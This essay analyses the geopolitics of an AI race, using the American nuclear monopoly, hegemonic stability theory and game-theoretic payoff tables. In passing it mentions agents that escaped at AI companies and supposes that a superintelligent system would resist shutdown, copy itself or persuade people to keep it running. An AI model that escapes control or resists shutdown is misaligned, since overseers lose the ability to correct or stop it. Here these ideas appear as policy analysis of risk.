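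A useful test is whether a country would mind its rival having the technology. The Kennedy administration publicized the electronic locks it was putting on American nuclear weapons partly because it hoped the Soviet Union would copy them. Locks that kept a rogue Soviet officer from firing a nuclear weapon would protect Americans too. By the same reasoning, AI companies could share methods for controlling AI systems with foreign competitors, unless those methods also made the systems more capable.

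Competition by itself gives nobody much reason to pay for remedies to shared problems. A company or government that develops a better weapon keeps most of the advantage, while one that develops a better way to check a treaty creates a public good, which benefits everyone, including its rivals. Nobody built Paine's treaty satellite, which would have served mainly the public, while HEXAGON survived because it also served the military.

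When protective technology advanced quickly, a government had usually paid for it or created the demand. Germany's guaranteed prices let solar companies profit from providing a public benefit, and Project Vela paid for seismometers while the arms race continued. In July 2026, AI developers asked Washington for similar help with tools to pace their work. One per cent of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for that year would be about $7.4 billion, which would pay for recording devices on far more than one rack of chips.

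## Whether one side's lead would solve the problem

Remedies that benefit everyone tend to go short of money because each country hopes another will pay. A country far ahead of the rest might pay anyway, since it would enjoy much of the benefit and could press others to contribute. Some people therefore hope that competition will solve shared problems by producing a good winner. For AI, their argument has four premises:

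- Somebody will build superintelligence, so the only choice is who builds it first.
- A responsible leader is better than the alternative, which in American debates means China.
- A lead buys time, because a country that is well ahead can slow down for safety and stay in front.
- The leader can then keep the peace and supply other public goods.

### Who holds the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined most of these ideas in June 2024. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts, he wanted the United States to compete fiercely for a "healthy lead", use part of that lead to work on safety, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human-level ability.

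American politicians in 2026 have mostly talked about winning the AI race. President Trump wrote in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, thinks the United States can keep its lead, according to *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (Seth, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

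Dario Amodei of Anthropic holds a more cautious version, in which American companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese ones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons, which are that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" and could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in a second essay on 30 November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

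Both sides have attacked this position. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump was right and that slowing down would help Beijing. The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily Online, in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed Amodei's claims to commercial interests and quoted an expert who called them "groundless". "Carefully preventing" is also generous, since Amodei admitted in the same essay that less severe incidents like OpenAI's escaped agents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

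### The German bomb that did not exist

The belief that a rival will develop a technology first has been wrong before. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project the next month. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bomb on Japan, which had never been close to building its own.

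The scientists' fear was reasonable in 1939, because nobody in America could see into German laboratories. It is less clear whether China is racing towards superintelligence now. *Triple Risk*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. It also noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if the two countries are in a race.

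Chinese companies are competing, however. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Zimmermann (2026) reports in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that it was quickly catching up with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company seeking customers differs from a government seeking to dominate the world, but a government could take over what the company has built, and it has more reason to do so if it believes the Americans are racing.

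### Kindleberger and the missing leader

The idea that a dominant country supplies public goods has support from economic history. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilized the world economy. A leader would have kept its market open to other countries' goods, continued lending abroad in bad times, and lent to banks during panics. Britain had done these things before 1914 but no longer had the money, and the United States, which did, was unwilling to take over.

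In 1930, the US Congress raised tariffs. When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, foreign loans came late and were too small, partly because France wanted political concessions in return. The panic spread to Germany, and in September Britain abandoned the gold standard. Political scientists later generalized Kindleberger's account of the crisis into hegemonic stability theory, the idea that the world economy is most open and stable when one state dominates it.

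The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that a small group can replace a leader if its members can agree on who pays. Suppose a public good costs $60 billion and brings the world $200 billion in benefits. A country that receives 40% of the benefits gains $80 billion, so it will pay the whole cost if nobody else does. If four countries split the benefits equally, each gains $50 billion and none will pay alone. But any two of them could pay $30 billion each and both come out ahead.

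Robert Keohane had raised another objection the year before, in *After Hegemony*. He argued that institutions a dominant state helps to create can survive its decline, because they let governments see what others are doing and are easier to maintain than to create. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, but governments went on cutting tariffs under the trade agreement it had sponsored in 1947. The objection has limits, though. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, leaving it unable to hear cases from December 2019. Other members could not replace the judges without American consent.

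Kindleberger's own example also shows that a country able to lead may decline to. The same was true when American power was at its height. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to win an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a military equal. The United States then paid to secure and dismantle thousands of former Soviet weapons, which made everyone safer. But it avoided intervening in the 1994 Rwandan genocide, which killed more than half a million people, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. Dominance gave the United States more options, but American politics still determined which ones it took.

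### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 to August 1949. If a technological lead can settle a rivalry, this one should have.

The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb sooner than most American officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build one. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had helped the Soviets, and their first bomb closely copied an American design.

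The American monopoly on the atomic bomb probably reassured Western Europe, and it let the United States bring its soldiers home. By 1947 the American armed forces had shrunk to about an eighth of their 1945 size. The bomb may also have deterred a Soviet attack, although there is no good evidence that Stalin was planning one.

The atomic bomb was much less useful for getting concessions. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to strengthen his position when he met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945. Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. While only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union brought communist governments to power across Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept the city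 supplied until the Soviets lifted the blockade the following May.

Some people wanted to use the American lead to impose a settlement. Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against the bomb, suggested in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The US government never tried this, partly because it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In May 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. By the time the Americans had enough bombs for the plan, their monopoly was nearly over.

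Truman also hated the idea. He told advisers in July 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Enforcing a settlement inside a huge country would also have required the army that the American public had just insisted on sending home.

So even a complete nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The United States did supply public goods in those years, including about $13 billion of aid to rebuild Western Europe. But the money came from an economy that made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and Congress approved the aid largely because it feared communism, so rivalry seems to have helped European recovery more than the bomb did.

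The monopoly also gave way to a long period of danger. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy estimated the chance of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

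A supporter of AI leadership can fairly reply that bombs were slow to make, while a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has chips to run the copy, so an AI lead might turn into military power much faster. But a rival can copy the system too, so the lead might also disappear much faster.

### How much time a lead buys

African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* estimates the American lead over China at about seven months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. By these figures, if the United States slowed down by seven months, it would gain roughly a third to a half of that time and have no lead left.

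One way to get more time is to slow China down. In July Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said Chinese companies were closing the gap by "distillation", or training their models on the outputs of American ones (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause development first and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

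Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a lead measured in months. More computing power allows more experiments and more AI systems at work in the economy or the armed forces. The United States could devote half of its chips to safety research and still have more than four times China's total for everything else. This is the best reason to think that slowing down would not mean losing. It depends on export controls holding and on American companies being able to pool their chips if they had to.

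### Would the lead be decisive?

*Against racing to AGI* examines whether the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Dominance might require a gap as large as that between level 15 and level 30, though supporters of a race seem to assume that at some point a one-level lead would be enough. A large gap is hard to open because AI companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, and a rival that was falling behind could sabotage the leader's data centres.

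The main reason to expect a large gap is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. A seven-month lead could then mean being many levels of capability ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but point out that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, which is hardest when progress is that fast.

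They make their case with a series of payoff tables. Each row below gives one state's scores at one stage of the argument, and the rival's scores mirror them.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
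| Count the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows are prisoner's dilemmas because each state does better to race whatever the other does, even when a joint race is made more dangerous. In the third row, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but racing still protects it if the rival races. Only the last row is a trust game.

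With the scores in the last row, holding back is the better choice if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on more than the order of the numbers, so this cutoff is only an illustration. The rise from 3 to 5 is also questionable, because it reflects benefits such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, which two states do not get just by not pursuing superintelligence.

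On the other hand, the second row overstates the benefit of racing. A state that races alone and loses control of its AI suffers whether or not others race, so its score of 4 should have fallen as well. If it fell below 3, the trust game would appear without any contribution from the last row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but supporters of a race have that case in mind.

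### Why the prize provokes rivals

Katzke and Futerman raise a different objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know it. An American project would then threaten the survival of China and Russia, giving them strong reason to stop it. They would erase the American lead if they could steal the technology, and might attack before it was finished if they could not.

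Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack, and think none of them will work. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size uses too much electricity and too many chips and people to stay secret. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

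The American nuclear monopoly supports the first half of this dilemma, since the Soviet Union responded with spying and a crash programme to build its own bomb rather than with an attack. The second half is weaker when the leader already has nuclear weapons, though a rival could still blockade Taiwan or sabotage equipment. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

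*The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example that seems to favour racing. An American government believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. So it builds. But if the attempt also brings a 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 85% of 90%, or 76.5%. The risk of disaster is then 23.5%, and holding back becomes the better choice. American restraint might also reduce the 20% risk by making a Chinese project less likely.

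Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust game. Their payoff table does not quite match this conclusion, because in it a state does better to hold back even when its rival races. Swapping two of the numbers would fix the table, and their argument does not depend on the numbers.

### Winning the race and losing control

The winner of an arms race usually keeps control of the weapon, but a country that won the race to superintelligent AI could lose control of it. That country would then be no safer than the one it had beaten. *Triple Risk* treats this loss of control as a new danger, alongside the old ones of losing the race and provoking a war. A superintelligent system with its own goals would have reason to resist being switched off, and could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running.

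If AI improves slowly, rivals keep up and nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. Sudden improvement could put one country far ahead, but it would also make that country more likely to lose control of its AI, because safety methods that worked on last month's system may fail on this month's and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

Rendall and his co-authors doubt that a leader would spend its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would regard a safety regime as an important goal, but they write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Amodei has more obviously thought about this, but he still expects to need more time than the lead provides. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and someone who puts it at 1% has much less reason to give up a lead than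 someone who puts it at 30%.

### If an authoritarian state won

Supporters of leadership have a strong reply. If a more trustworthy country holds back, a dictatorship might take the lead, and that restraint would do little to help the people living under it. Nazi Germany was defeated by other countries rather than reformed from within, and no outside power could have defeated it if it had already ruled the world. A dictator with superintelligence might need neither soldiers nor workers and could watch everybody, so such a regime might last for a very long time.

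The risk worth taking to prevent permanent dictatorship depends on how bad it would be and how much more likely holding back would make it. Suppose someone considers dictatorship half as bad as human extinction and believes that holding back would raise its chance from 10% to 30%. For them, that increase of 20 percentage points is as bad as a 10-point increase in the risk of extinction, so racing is justified if it raises extinction risk by less than 10 points. People who disagree about the race often disagree about one of these numbers rather than about the value of freedom.

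Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton considered the possibility that it would set fire to the atmosphere. He later said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that risk with all of humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Compton's position is easier to defend because people have escaped from slavery, whereas extinction is irreversible. That reason would be weaker if the dictatorship were permanent.

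The reply also omits the winner's domestic politics. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled superintelligence would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. This could be a president, a company or a few officials, and a secret, hurried project would give courts and legislatures little chance to restrain them. The United States has much better protections against this than China does. But those protections were never designed for such a concentration of power, and supporters of the race are relying on them to survive it.

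### What a winner would owe everyone else

People in other countries would bear much of the risk of a race without having voted for it. That gives them a claim to some say in how the leader runs it, and to a share of the benefits if it goes well. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that they may get neither. British scientists helped build the bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

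Foreign users of AI experienced a milder form of this in 2026, when the US government briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. It lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. African Futures and Innovation attributes the reversal partly to the government's fear of losing its narrow lead to China. If so, an unchallenged leader would have had one less reason to restore access.

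A winner would owe other countries at least security from attack, the freedom to govern themselves, and access to inventions such as new medicines. But the commitment problem arises again, because a state that could dominate everyone would lose nothing by breaking a promise to provide these things. Other countries would have to obtain guarantees while the leader still depended on those countries. The United States currently relies on Taiwan for chips and on a Dutch company, ASML, which is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If AI let the United States do without these suppliers, they would lose their bargaining power.

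### Whether a balance is safer

African Futures and Innovation welcomes the narrowing gap. It argues that rough equality is probably a precondition for governing AI, and that countries have used nuclear weapons only when a single country possessed them. The claim about nuclear weapons is true, but it rests on two bombings in one week, at the end of a world war. The United States then kept its monopoly for four years without using the weapons again. Equality also didn't follow quickly, since in 1962 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

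The first point has more support. The superpowers limited their long-range missiles only in 1972, once their forces were roughly equal, and China still refuses to discuss reductions because its arsenal is smaller. But the 1963 test ban came while the United States was well ahead, so agreements do not always require equality.

Equality also has drawbacks. In a study of wars between 1816 and 1965, the political scientist Stuart Bremer found that two states were less likely to fight when one was far stronger than the other. The weaker state may have given in instead, which would have kept the peace without achieving much justice. In the models of AI races, evenly matched rivals are the most tempted to neglect safety. A balance may therefore help two governments negotiate, but make it more dangerous if they fail to agree.

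Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 to enforce a balance by threat. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, first through covert action and cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. The threat is meant to deter every power from trying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time but not last, because better chips and methods would eventually let developers build superintelligence without large data centres. A government could also attack the wrong building. If data centres became too secure to hack, only the bombing threat would remain, and each side would have to guess from outside what the other's computers were doing.
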